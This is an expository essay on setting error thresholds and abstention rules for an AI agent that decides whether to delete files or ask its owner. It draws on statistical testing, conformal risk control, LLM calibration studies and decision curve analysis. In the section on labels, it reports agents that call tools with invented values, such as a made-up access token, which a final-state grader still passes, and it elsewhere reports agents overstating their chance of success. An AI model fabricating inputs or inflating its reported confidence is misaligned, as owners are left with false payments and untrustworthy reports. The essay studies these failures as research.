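The Bayesian statisticians L. J. Savage and Dennis Lindley objected to using the same α in experiments of different strength. Suppose each scan of a file gives a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for contracts and 1 for drafts. The agent can make several independent scans and average the scores. The table shows the best test with an α of 5%.

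| Scans per file | Contracts deleted | Drafts kept | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 74% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 9 | 5% | 8.8% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 5% | 0.9% | 0.24 |
| 25 | 5% | 0.04% | 0.014 |

If half the files are contracts, the last column also shows how many kept drafts count as much as one deleted contract. With one scan, the test treats deleting a contract as about three times as bad as keeping a draft. With 25 scans, it treats keeping one draft as equal to deleting 72 contracts. The owner's losses and the mix of files are the same in both cases. The agent has better evidence with 25 scans, but the fixed α means it must use nearly all of the improvement to remove more drafts.

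An owner can see the problem without stating any losses. Suppose the agent has two folders, each with 1,000 contracts and 1,000 drafts, and can scan each file once in the first folder and 25 times in the second. With an α of 5% in both folders, it deletes 100 contracts and keeps about 741 drafts. With an α of 9% in the first and 0.6% in the second, it deletes about 96 contracts and keeps about 640 drafts. The agent makes fewer errors of both kinds with the unequal values, so any owner should prefer them. The errand agent wasted questions on day two for the same reason, but there the mix of cases changed, not the strength of the evidence.

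### Measuring the inconsistency

In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) calculate how badly a fixed α violates consistency. They build on Bruno de Finetti's idea that a person's probabilities are incoherent if bets the person considers fair can be combined so that the person is sure to lose. They treat a preference for one test over another as a willingness to bet on the difference between the two tests' risks.

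Their example uses a single measurement from the same normal distribution and counts both errors as equally bad. When the standard deviation is 1, moving from a 10% test to a 5% test lowers the type I error rate by 5 percentage points and raises the type II error rate by 13, which is worthwhile only if the hypothesis under test has a probability of at least 72.2%. When the standard deviation is 2, moving from 5% to 1% would lower the type I rate by 4 points and raise the type II rate by 9.2, so staying at 5% makes sense only if the hypothesis has a probability of at most 69.8%. No single probability meets both conditions, as somebody who always prefers the 5% test would need.

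A gambler could exploit these two preferences for a certain profit. Schervish and colleagues divide the guaranteed loss by the amount the other side must set aside to cover each bet, which gives 2.4% in this case. They then look for the worst pair of bets. The 5% test is optimal at a prior probability of 75.9% when the standard deviation is 1, and 66.8% when it is 2. If p₀ is the higher probability and p₁ the lower, the largest rate of loss is

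(p₀ − p₁)/(1 + p₀ − p₁) = 0.091/1.091, or about 8.3%.

This percentage depends on how one measures the size of the bets, and they consider six methods. It would be zero if the two prior probabilities were the same, and it grows with the difference between them, so it can distinguish a slightly inconsistent set of tests from a badly inconsistent one.

### Replies from the other side

One reply is that scientists don't bet, and Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, accepts much of this. The gambler has to multiply each bet by a suitable number to guarantee a loss, and Malinsky finds no convincing meaning for these multipliers in a laboratory, where a scientist has no reason to run the same test repeatedly on the same data. But he shows that the objection to a fixed α still holds without gambling or prior probabilities. If a scientist prefers lower risks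 and applies this preference to the combined risk of several tests, a fixed α can be worse than another set of tests whatever the truth is, as it was for the two folders.

The reply is also weaker for an AI agent than for a scientist. The errand agent makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so a multiplier can be the number of files of each type. The owner bears the combined losses whether or not anyone calls the decisions bets.

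Another reply is that α can vary from one problem to another. Malinsky describes the 5% convention as an extension of Neyman and Pearson's theory, which leaves the level open. Physicists use a much stricter convention for announcing a new particle, about 3 in 10 million, because false discoveries do serious harm. Malinsky argues that even this level should vary with the amount of data. The Bayesian statistician I. J. Good recommended a stricter level for larger samples. *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2014) instead recommends keeping the level fixed and considering the test's sensitivity when interpreting the result. That may work for a scientist writing a paper, but an agent has to decide whether to act, for example whether to delete a file.

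Choosing α according to the losses alone may not remove the inconsistency, because the strength of the evidence matters too. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which a statistician tests whether an effect with a known maximum size is exactly zero. The statistician sets α at 10% when both errors are equally bad and at 5% when a type I error is twice as bad. A gambler can still guarantee a profit, although it is only about 0.00016 of the loss from one type II error. Schervish and colleagues show that nobody can guarantee a profit this way if the effect has no maximum size.

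If a designer does adjust α for both the losses and the evidence, the tests start to look Bayesian. Wald proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for every non-Bayesian procedure there is a Bayesian one whose risk is no higher, whatever the truth is. The theorem doesn't identify the right prior probabilities, so it gives little help to a designer who has no idea what they are.

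The strongest reply is that people often don't share the same priors or losses. A limit on the share of contracts deleted holds whether contracts are common or rare, and two people can both check it even if they disagree about how much a contract is worth. *Imbalanced classification* adds that it can be "difficult or immoral" to put a number on some losses, such as those from missing a severe disease. It mentions a fallback that sets the losses in inverse proportion to class sizes. If there are 49 drafts for every contract, deleting a contract counts as 49 times as bad as keeping a draft. But these losses cancel out the class sizes, so the likelihood-ratio cut-off is always 1, however bad the errors actually are.

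In *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, Berger (2003) proposes reconciling the two sides by calculating error probabilities separately for evidence of different strengths. The results match the posterior probabilities a Bayesian would get from a standard prior.

### Neyman–Pearson classification

A designer applying the lemma to real files doesn't know how probable each kind of evidence is among contracts or among drafts. Neyman–Pearson classification uses a trained model's scores in place of these probabilities. It limits the share of one class, such as contracts, that the classifier gets wrong, and then minimises errors on the other class.

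Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show that the obvious way to set the threshold is unreliable. For each of 1,000 simulated datasets, they picked the loosest threshold that kept the observed error rate on the protected class at or below 5%. The true error rate exceeded 5% in about half the datasets. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

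Their own method uses order statistics, which are the scores of the protected cases ranked from lowest to highest. The designer sets aside some contracts that played no part in training the model, scores them, and chooses one of those scores as the threshold. The agent deletes a new file only if its score for being a draft is higher. If the threshold is the kth lowest of n scores, the probability that the true share of contracts deleted exceeds α is at most

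v(k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. This is the chance that, if the agent's true rate were exactly α, at most n − k of the n contracts would score above the threshold. Tong and colleagues call it a bound on the violation rate. The designer picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the acceptable chance of missing the target.

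The strictest available threshold is the highest score, for which v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ. With α and δ both at 5%, v(n) must be at most 0.05. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.0485, the designer needs at least 59 contracts to set the threshold. By default, the method uses half the protected cases to train the model and half to set the threshold, which brings the total to 118. With α at 1% and δ still at 5%, the minimum for setting the threshold is 299.

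With 59 contracts, every one must be at or below the threshold. With 200, the designer can allow four above it, whereas the obvious method would allow ten. More data reduces the relative size of this safety margin, so the agent can delete more drafts while keeping the guarantee.

Tong and colleagues applied the method to predicting state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded a mass killing. Half of those 60 were available for setting the threshold, too few to support a 5% limit on missed killings with 95% confidence. They suggest that a 20% limit at 90% confidence might be reasonable for political scientists willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

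Limiting errors on one class can cause many more on the other. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (Simić, 2020) applied a related method to a neural network that tests whether a sample comes from a normal distribution. The original network wrongly rejected 12.8% of the normal samples and wrongly accepted 5% of the others. Limiting wrong rejections to 5% raised wrong acceptances to 17.1%, and limiting them to 1% raised wrong acceptances to 31%.

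### What the limit covers

The guarantee covers the share of contracts that the agent deletes, while selective risk also depends on how common contracts are. Suppose an agent deletes 5% of contracts and 80% of drafts, and asks about everything else. The table shows the results for different mixes of 1,000 files.

| Contracts among the files | Contracts deleted | Drafts deleted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
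| 20 | 1 | 784 | 0.13% |
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 5.9% |
| 900 | 45 | 80 | 36% |

The agent meets the same 5% limit in every row. This makes the limit useful when the mix of files changes from day to day, as long as the contracts themselves still resemble those the designer used to set the threshold. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how far to trust the agent's deletions. Neyman and Pearson mentioned in a footnote that if people used the accepted samples and discarded the rest, other ideas of value might apply, but they did not pursue this.

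Tong and colleagues assume that the cases within each class are independent and follow the same distribution. Without this assumption, a limit on errors can fail. In Simić's experiment, the limit on wrongly accepted samples did not hold for some larger samples from a group of distributions that differed from those in the training data.

### Losses settled after seeing the data

A fixed α is also a problem when the loss becomes clear only after the evidence has been collected. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, gives the example of a vaccine study. Officials plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the vaccine passes the test. The result is much stronger than they needed, and the virus is spreading faster than expected, so they consider vaccinating everyone over 40. Vaccinating this larger group would waste more if the vaccine didn't work, and the original α wasn't chosen for that decision.

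It may seem natural to use the p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the hypothesis under test is true. Suppose the errand agent's owner will accept an expected loss of at most $1 per contract examined. The agent can archive a file, delete it, or delete it along with its backups, and if the file is a contract these lose $20, $100 and $500. The agent takes the most drastic action for which the p-value times the loss is at most $1. For contracts, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent therefore archives 4% of them, deletes 0.8% and deletes another 0.2% along with their backups. The expected loss is

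4% × $20 + 0.8% × $100 + 0.2% × $500 = $2.60.

This is more than twice the limit, and Grünwald shows that the excess can grow without bound as more actions become available. The same problem can occur with only two actions if the losses depend on the data.

Grünwald's solution uses e-values. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. The designer must choose its formula before seeing the data. One example is the likelihood ratio of a draft to a contract. The agent takes the most drastic action whose loss, if the file is a contract, is at most the e-value times the limit. With a limit of $1 and an e-value of 60, the agent can archive the file but not delete it.

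The limit holds because the loss on a contract never exceeds $1 times the e-value, and the e-value averages at most 1 for contracts. The expected loss on a contract is therefore at most $1, regardless of who sets the losses, when they do so, or whether they have already seen the evidence. Grünwald also proves that if a rule meets the limit and no other rule that meets it is better, the rule must use an e-value in this way. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for tests in which α is chosen after the data are seen. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) describes this approach as the only one aimed at a strict generalisation of Neyman and Pearson's.

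This could help an agent that learns the stakes as it works. It might read a file, decide that the file is probably a draft, and only then discover that the backup has failed. It can raise its estimate of the loss from $20 to $5,000 and keep the same evidence, but the e-value now has to be at least 5,000. The method could also help when people disagree about the loss. If they all accept the $1 limit, an e-value of 60 is enough for anyone who puts the loss at $60 or less.

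This flexibility makes the agent more cautious. With nine scans and an α of 5%, the Neyman–Pearson test deletes 91% of drafts. If the agent uses the likelihood ratio as an e-value, it needs a ratio of at least 20 and deletes only 69%. The e-value rule also ignores how common contracts are. Suppose a mistake costs $500 and a question costs $1. When half the files are contracts, Chow's rule requires a likelihood ratio above 499, almost the same as the 500 required by the e-value rule with a $1 limit. When one file in 50 is a contract, Chow's rule requires a ratio of about 10, while the e-value rule still requires 500.

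Someone also has to state the loss before the agent acts, so e-values don't help if the loss becomes clear only after the file is gone. If the expected loss has no finite value, no e-value is high enough. Grünwald notes that researchers began developing e-values systematically only in 2019, and that nobody has yet worked out a good one for many standard problems.

### The third action

The argument about exchange rates also applies to abstention, because any fixed error rate implies an exchange rate that changes with the circumstances. But an abstaining agent has a third action in addition to the two available in a test. Neyman and Pearson allowed an investigator to "remain in doubt" but didn't assign doubt its own loss. Wald's theory comes closer, since it lets the investigator gather more observations before deciding and assigns a loss to gathering them. Asking the owner a question is similar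 to making another observation, except that the owner may also take over the decision.

If the errand agent can only delete a file or ask about it, asking about a draft resembles a type II error, since the agent fails to delete something it should have deleted. In a test, keeping a contract is correct and incurs no loss, but asking about a contract still takes up the owner's time. A designer who looks only at α and β will miss the loss from those questions, which can be most of the total if most of the files are contracts.

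If the agent can also keep a file without asking, it needs two cut-offs. With losses of $20 for deleting a contract, $2 for keeping a draft and $1 for asking, Chow's rule puts them at a 95% and a 50% probability that the file is a draft. When half the files are contracts, these correspond to likelihood ratios of 19 and 1. The agent deletes the files with "draft" in the name, asks about the other old unsigned files, and keeps the rest. If it couldn't ask, the single cut-off would be a likelihood ratio of 10, and it would keep the files it now asks about.

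A limit on deleted contracts sets only the upper cut-off. The designer could set the lower one with a second limit, on the share of drafts that the agent keeps without asking. In a two-action test, tightening one limit makes the other harder to meet, so the designer can see the drawback of the extra safety. An agent that can abstain can meet both limits, however strict, by asking about every file. Someone then has to answer all those questions, and neither error rate includes that work.

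## What each rule needs from the model and the data

Designers can't follow either rule exactly, because they don't know the risk of every case and have only a model's estimates and some past cases. Chow's rule needs those estimates to be accurate near the threshold. The error-rate rule needs a target that the model can reach and enough correctly labelled cases that resemble the ones to come.

### When a stated 3% is really 12%

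If an error is again counted as 20 times as bad as a question, the errand agent's threshold is 5%. Suppose the agent estimates a 3% risk of error for each of 100 actions, but the true risk is 12%. It expects 3 errors, equivalent to 60 questions. Asking about every action would take 100 questions, so it acts without asking. It then makes about 12 errors, equivalent to 240 questions, which is 140 more than if it had asked.

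Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence, and the difference grows as the loss from a wrong action rises. If the agent estimated a 12% risk for each of 100 actions and only 3% would go wrong, it would ask 100 questions and lose 100 units, when acting would have lost 60. A needless question wastes at most 1 unit, while an action that the agent should have deferred can lose up to 19 units more than a question.

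Weighting errors heavily also requires finer risk estimates. If one error counts as much as 1,000 questions, the threshold is a 0.1% risk of error, and the agent has to distinguish a risk of one in 500 from one in 5,000. Models usually output their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, so the agent would act only when that number was 100.

### Confidence in answers

The best models' stated confidence is fairly good on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both since superseded, scored 0.103, and a human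 volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated on average but still be inaccurate at the top of the scale, the range that matters for a 5% threshold. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on mathematical proofs and compared confidence with accuracy at the highest of five confidence levels. The gap was less than 1 percentage point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 points for Gemini 3.1.

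Models also differ widely when they have to find the evidence themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models search a folder of synthetic financial documents and answer 41 questions, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and got 94.8% of those right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5 also became somewhat overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 93.5% and 88.9% of answers right.

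The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the real gaps are probably smaller. At its measured error rate of about 17%, GPT-5.6-sol loses an average of 3.4 units per answer when an error counts as 20 questions. Abstaining whenever stated confidence was below 95% would still have let most of those answers through.

### Confidence in actions

Models are much more overconfident about whether they can complete a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked the same models to review the results and estimate the chance that each was correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and, before it tried each one, asked for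 its chance of settling it.

| Model | Task | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software changes | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software changes | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software changes | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The model settled nine open conjectures, which is remarkable but well short of the roughly 54 it had predicted. It had also selected the problems itself, keeping only those it rated as having at least a 50% chance of success, and a list selected this way tends to include problems whose difficulty the model underestimated.

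Working on a task doesn't reliably correct an agent's estimate of whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through software tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, GPT and Claude usually grew less confident as they worked, but by about the same amount whether they were going to succeed or fail. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. Tools can also make agents overconfident, as *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found with web search.

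Even accurate error estimates for single steps aren't enough to calculate the risk of a whole task. Suppose each of ten steps has a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, but if they always occur together, it is 1%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes this point with its own counterexample. In its experiments on real runs, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. An owner who cares about the whole task therefore needs an estimate of its overall risk.

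### Confidence and the decision to act

Some models do act on their estimates, which makes overconfidence harmful. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. Compared with succeeding, declining a contract leaves a model $1 worse off and failing leaves it $2 worse off, so Chow's rule is to accept when the chance of failure is below 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them, and accepting every one would earn nothing on average.

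The models' choices were roughly consistent with their own estimates, allowing for some risk aversion, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, even after seeing its earlier failures, and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half and made a profit. This suggests that inflated confidence may have been the main reason GPT-5 mini answered too many questions under stated payoffs.

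Other experiments found a gap between what a model estimates and what it does. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions that nobody could reliably answer, such as whether the price of bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. Each model could make a prediction, search the web or decline. Models made a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% of the time when they also saw a panel of market indicators. In a separate test, panels of invented figures had almost the same effect as real ones. These rates are averages over models that differed widely. Four never made a prediction, and three made one whatever they saw.

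The models' stated probabilities barely changed. With the full panel, they were at least 15 points away from 50% in only 7.5% of cases. Ordinary software comparing them with a 5% threshold would have deferred more than 92% of the cases. A designer who wants to use Chow's rule should therefore have the model estimate the probability and have software compare it with the threshold.

However, software can't use a warning that the model doesn't produce at the right moment. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where a fact about a person should have stopped them from confirming an action. When asked, the models answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the fact was on the current page, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier.

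### Repairing the estimates

A designer with labelled cases can correct overconfidence without retraining the model. If 12 of 100 past actions rated at 3% went wrong, the designer can treat that rating as 12%, and the agent will ask. The result is unlikely to be chance, because if the true risk were 5%, fewer than 1 in 200 such samples would contain 12 or more errors. At moderate thresholds, Chow's rule therefore needs fairly few labels, as long as they come from cases near the threshold. But at a threshold of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 cases without an error to show that one group of actions is safe enough.

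*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a system built this way. The system estimates the chance that an agent's memory is wrong from several clues, including the model's stated confidence and the memory's age and source. It then calibrates the estimate on separate data before applying losses for outcomes such as sending a message to the wrong person.

Correcting an agent's probability estimates doesn't help it tell good cases from bad. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from stated to observed probabilities, and reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. But the model had given a successful change a higher estimate than a failed one only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and Platt scaling doesn't change how the estimates are ranked. After the correction, most estimates would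 be near the average success rate of 35%. An agent with a 5% error threshold would then defer almost everything, which is the right decision given such poor information but makes the agent useless.

Poor ranking hurts the error-rate rule too. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) divides the gap between a real abstaining classifier and an ideal one into five sources of error, and uses this to explain why calibration alone can't fix the ranking. Khaitan and colleagues' model, by contrast, ranked conjectures usefully but greatly overestimated its chances. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

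Training can improve both. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome of a simulated household task. Its average calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and it performed the tasks no worse. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An error of up to 12 points is still large compared with a 5% threshold.

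### Labels that miss the error

The error-rate rule does not need accurate probabilities, but it depends entirely on the labels. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which the user omits a required detail and supplies it on the next turn. The agent should ask for the missing detail, which GPT-5.4 did in 44% of these conversations and Gemini 3 Pro did in 85%. Other agents often called a tool with an invented value, such as a made-up access token.

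The benchmark's grader compares only the final state with the correct one, so it can pass an agent that invents a value and corrects it later. With a real bank account, the first payment would already have gone out before the correction. If the owner calibrated the errand agent on labels like these, the agent could meet a 1% target while regularly making up account numbers. Using the same labels to correct the probabilities for Chow's rule would also make the correction unreliable.

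### Targets that a model can't reach

Even with good labels, there may be no threshold that meets the target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tested this on tasks such as finding names in text, extracting data into a fixed format and answering factual questions. It used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and up to six confidence scores. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their risk, the average loss on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 3% on the easiest dataset to 80% on the hardest.

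The study combined models, datasets and scores with four strict targets, from 5% to 20%, to produce 716 configurations. It tried to certify a threshold for each one using three statistical bounds.

| Bound | Configurations certified | Share of 716 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, which ignores how much the losses vary | 51 | 7.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the observed variation | 72 | 10.1% |
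| A bound based on betting and e-values | 80 | 11.2% |

The certificates were reliable on new data from the same source. No certified threshold had an error rate above its target in the main test, and in a repeat with five random splits of the data, each bound failed only once in several hundred certificates. But about 90% of the configurations got no certificate. Looser targets helped somewhat, but even at 40%, the best bound certified only 28% of the configurations for finding names and 13% of those for answering questions.

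An error-rate procedure that lacks evidence still fails in a better way than Chow's rule does when confidence is inflated. The procedure returns no threshold, so the designer learns that something is wrong, whereas an agent using Chow's rule keeps acting.

### The abstention floor

Most of the failures have a simple explanation: the models made too many errors. Let μ be the error rate if the agent acts on everything, and let p be its coverage. To meet the target, errors among the cases it acts on can make up at most α × p of all cases. The deferred cases can contain at most one error each, or 1 − p in total. Together they have to account for all the errors, so

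μ ≤ α × p + (1 − p).

Rearranging gives the smallest possible share of deferrals:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The study's largest model had a risk of 24% when finding names in news text. To meet a target of 10%, it has to defer at least (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 15.6%, of cases, whatever score or statistical bound is used. Suppose it makes 240 errors in 1,000 cases. If it defers 156 of those errors and nothing else, 84 errors remain in 844 cases, just under 10%.

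The agent reaches the floor only if it would have got every deferred case wrong. If a share q of the deferred cases would have been errors, the 1 − α in the formula becomes q − α.

| Share of deferred cases that would have been errors | Deferrals needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 24% (deferring at random) | 100% |

The designer can estimate μ from a sample of labelled cases before calibration. For the coding agent that failed at 65% of its tasks, a 10% target means deferring at least 61%, and in practice far more, since its confidence was barely better than guessing at separating successes from failures. This minimum is lower for stronger models. Chow's rule sets no error target, but a weak model with accurate probabilities will also defer most of its work under it when the penalty for errors is high.

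### Learning when to abstain

So far the designer has had a trained model and needed only to set its threshold. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) examines how much abstention can help a system that is still learning the task. The system sees n correctly labelled examples and then answers new questions, each with two possible answers. Scoring follows the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence target t, so an error scores K = 1/(1 − t) points less than a correct answer.

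The system is given a class of functions, such as rules of the form "an invoice is suspect if it is above a certain amount", but not which of them determines the correct answers. Jiang compares the best learner that may abstain with the best one that must always answer, measuring each by its largest expected shortfall from a perfect score over all functions in the class and all mixes of questions.

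When t is at most 1/2, the two shortfalls are equal, so abstaining brings no gain. This matches Chow's rule with two labels, which gives an agent no reason to abstain once d/e reaches 1/2.

Above t = 1/2, abstention can reduce the shortfall by a factor of 1 to K/2, depending on the class of functions. The maximum factor is 2 at a target of 75%, 5 at 90%, and 10 at the errand agent's target of 95%, where K is 20.

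| What the system has to learn | Reduction in the shortfall from abstaining |
|---|---|
| A list of unrelated yes-or-no facts | K/2 |
| A single cut-off, such as an amount | Roughly proportional to K |
| Which of many features must all be present | Roughly proportional to log K, with enough examples |
| A default answer with a few exceptions that could be anywhere | Less than 2, with enough examples |

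A high penalty for errors doesn't guarantee that abstention will help much. For a learner that always answers, the shortfall grows in proportion to the penalty. If the correct answer changes at a single cut-off, abstention removes this growth, because the learner needs to abstain only in the narrow range between the nearest examples on either side. It then needs roughly the same number of examples at a penalty of 200 as at 20. If there are scattered exceptions, it needs about ten times as many at 200, because any file it hasn't seen could be an exception. It has to either risk a heavily penalized error or abstain on nearly everything.

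If the agent sees only file names, a folder of drafts with a few signed contracts resembles the case in the last row of the table. If it opens each file and looks for a signature, the problem is much closer to a single cut-off, and abstaining helps more. Jiang's results describe worst cases with perfect labels and omit constant factors, so they don't predict how many questions a particular agent will ask. They suggest that when errors are serious, better evidence about each file may help more than a better threshold.

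### When the cases change

Both rules fail when new cases stop resembling the labelled ones. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the 10% target. A method that adjusted the threshold after each case also exceeded it in 14 of 16, at each of the seven settings tried. The models' risk on the new datasets was at least 40%, so even perfect selection would have meant deferring a third of the cases. Switching to Chow's rule wouldn't solve this, because the corrected probabilities would be out of date even though d/e would still be right. A third method met the target in all 16 transfers by abstaining whenever it lacked the evidence to certify the error rate, but it needed the correct result for every case, including those it deferred. The errand agent gets some of this information from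 the owner's replies to its questions, but somebody has to check a sample of the actions it takes by itself.

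## Who can say what an error costs, and how others can challenge it

Labelled cases can show how often an agent is wrong, but not how many questions are worth asking to avoid one mistake. Somebody has to judge that, and the people affected may want to know who decided and why.

### Asking for an exchange rate

Doctors have a similar problem when they decide which men to send for a prostate biopsy, an unpleasant test that can cause infection. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, suggest asking a doctor how many men they would biopsy to find one aggressive cancer. If the answer is 10, nine of those biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor treats a delayed diagnosis as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The answer also gives the threshold, a 10% risk of cancer.

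The owner of the errand agent could say how many actions they would be willing to check to catch one bad action. An answer of 20 means 19 needless stops for each useful one, and a threshold of 5%. The ratio e/d, which measures the harm of an error in stops, is then 20, because the useful stop takes the owner's time too. The doctors' exchange rate includes only the needless stops, so it is always one lower than e/d.

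People who can't settle on a single number may still be able to give a range and defend its ends. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist who uses a risk threshold of about 10%, while some fellow urologists would biopsy at 6% or 7%. The urologist rules out anything below 5%, which is roughly the share of all 70-year-olds with high-grade cancer and only just above the 4% infection rate from biopsies. At the other end, few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. Others can check these reasons. For example, if a new technique cut infections to 1%, the urologist would have one fewer reason for the 5% floor.

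The threshold also depends on how effective the intervention is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, only patients with a heart attack risk above 10% should take it. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. The same reasoning applies when an agent asks its owner about an action. If an error costs $20 and a question costs $1, the threshold is 5% when the owner spots every bad action they are asked about, but 10% when they spot only half.

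Some researchers doubt that anyone can measure these values. *Decision curve analysis revisited* treats the ratio of loss to profit as subjective and likely to differ between clinicians and between patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* calls the two quantities unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a predicted risk without something to compare it with. A doctor who can't tell whether a 40% risk is high or low can't use it to decide on a biopsy. A threshold is therefore needed even when it is hard to choose, and the difficulty is a reason to be open about how rough it is.

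### Choosing between two checks

People often need to agree on much less than an exact price. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a way to compare prediction models over a range of thresholds. For N cases and a threshold p, the formula is

net benefit = (true positives/N) − (false positives/N) × p/(1 − p).

For an agent, a true positive is a harmful action that a check stops, and a false positive is a needless stop. The last term converts needless stops into an equivalent number of harmful actions. At a threshold of 10%, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, so nine needless stops cancel out the benefit of stopping one harmful action.

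Suppose 10 of an agent's next 1,000 actions would be harmful, and the owner can install one of two checks. Check A stops 8 of the harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Check B stops 6 of the harmful actions and 5 harmless ones. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 actions for each check and for stopping everything.

| Needless stops that one harmful action is worth | Threshold | Check A | Check B | Stop everything |
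|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 3.6 | 5.4 | −100 |
| 17.5 | 5.4% | 5.7 | 5.7 | −46.6 |
| 49 | 2% | 7.2 | 5.9 | −10.2 |
| 499 | 0.2% | 7.9 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Check A catches two more harmful actions at the price of 35 more needless stops. Check B is therefore better only if one harmful action is worth fewer than 35/2, or 17.5, needless stops. Somebody who says 20 and somebody who says 200 should both choose A, and people who say 5 and 15 should both choose B. They need to settle their disagreement only if they fall on opposite sides of 17.5, and even then they can argue about that one figure. (If they can't agree, minimax regret over the range is one fallback.)

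The dividing line depends on the test results, which may be unreliable with only 10 harmful actions. The line would be at 35 if check A had caught 7 of them, and at about 12 if it had caught 9. People whose error weights are near the line may do better to collect more test cases before they argue about values.

A check can also take a lot of time or money to run. To allow for this, Vickers and colleagues ask how many times, at most, someone would run a perfect test to find one true case. Suppose check A needs a slow second model, and the owner would run an equally slow but perfect check on at most 500 actions to catch one harmful one. One in 500 is 2 in 1,000, so check A's net benefit per 1,000 actions drops by 2. At an exchange rate of 49, it falls from 7.2 to 5.2, and check B becomes the better choice.

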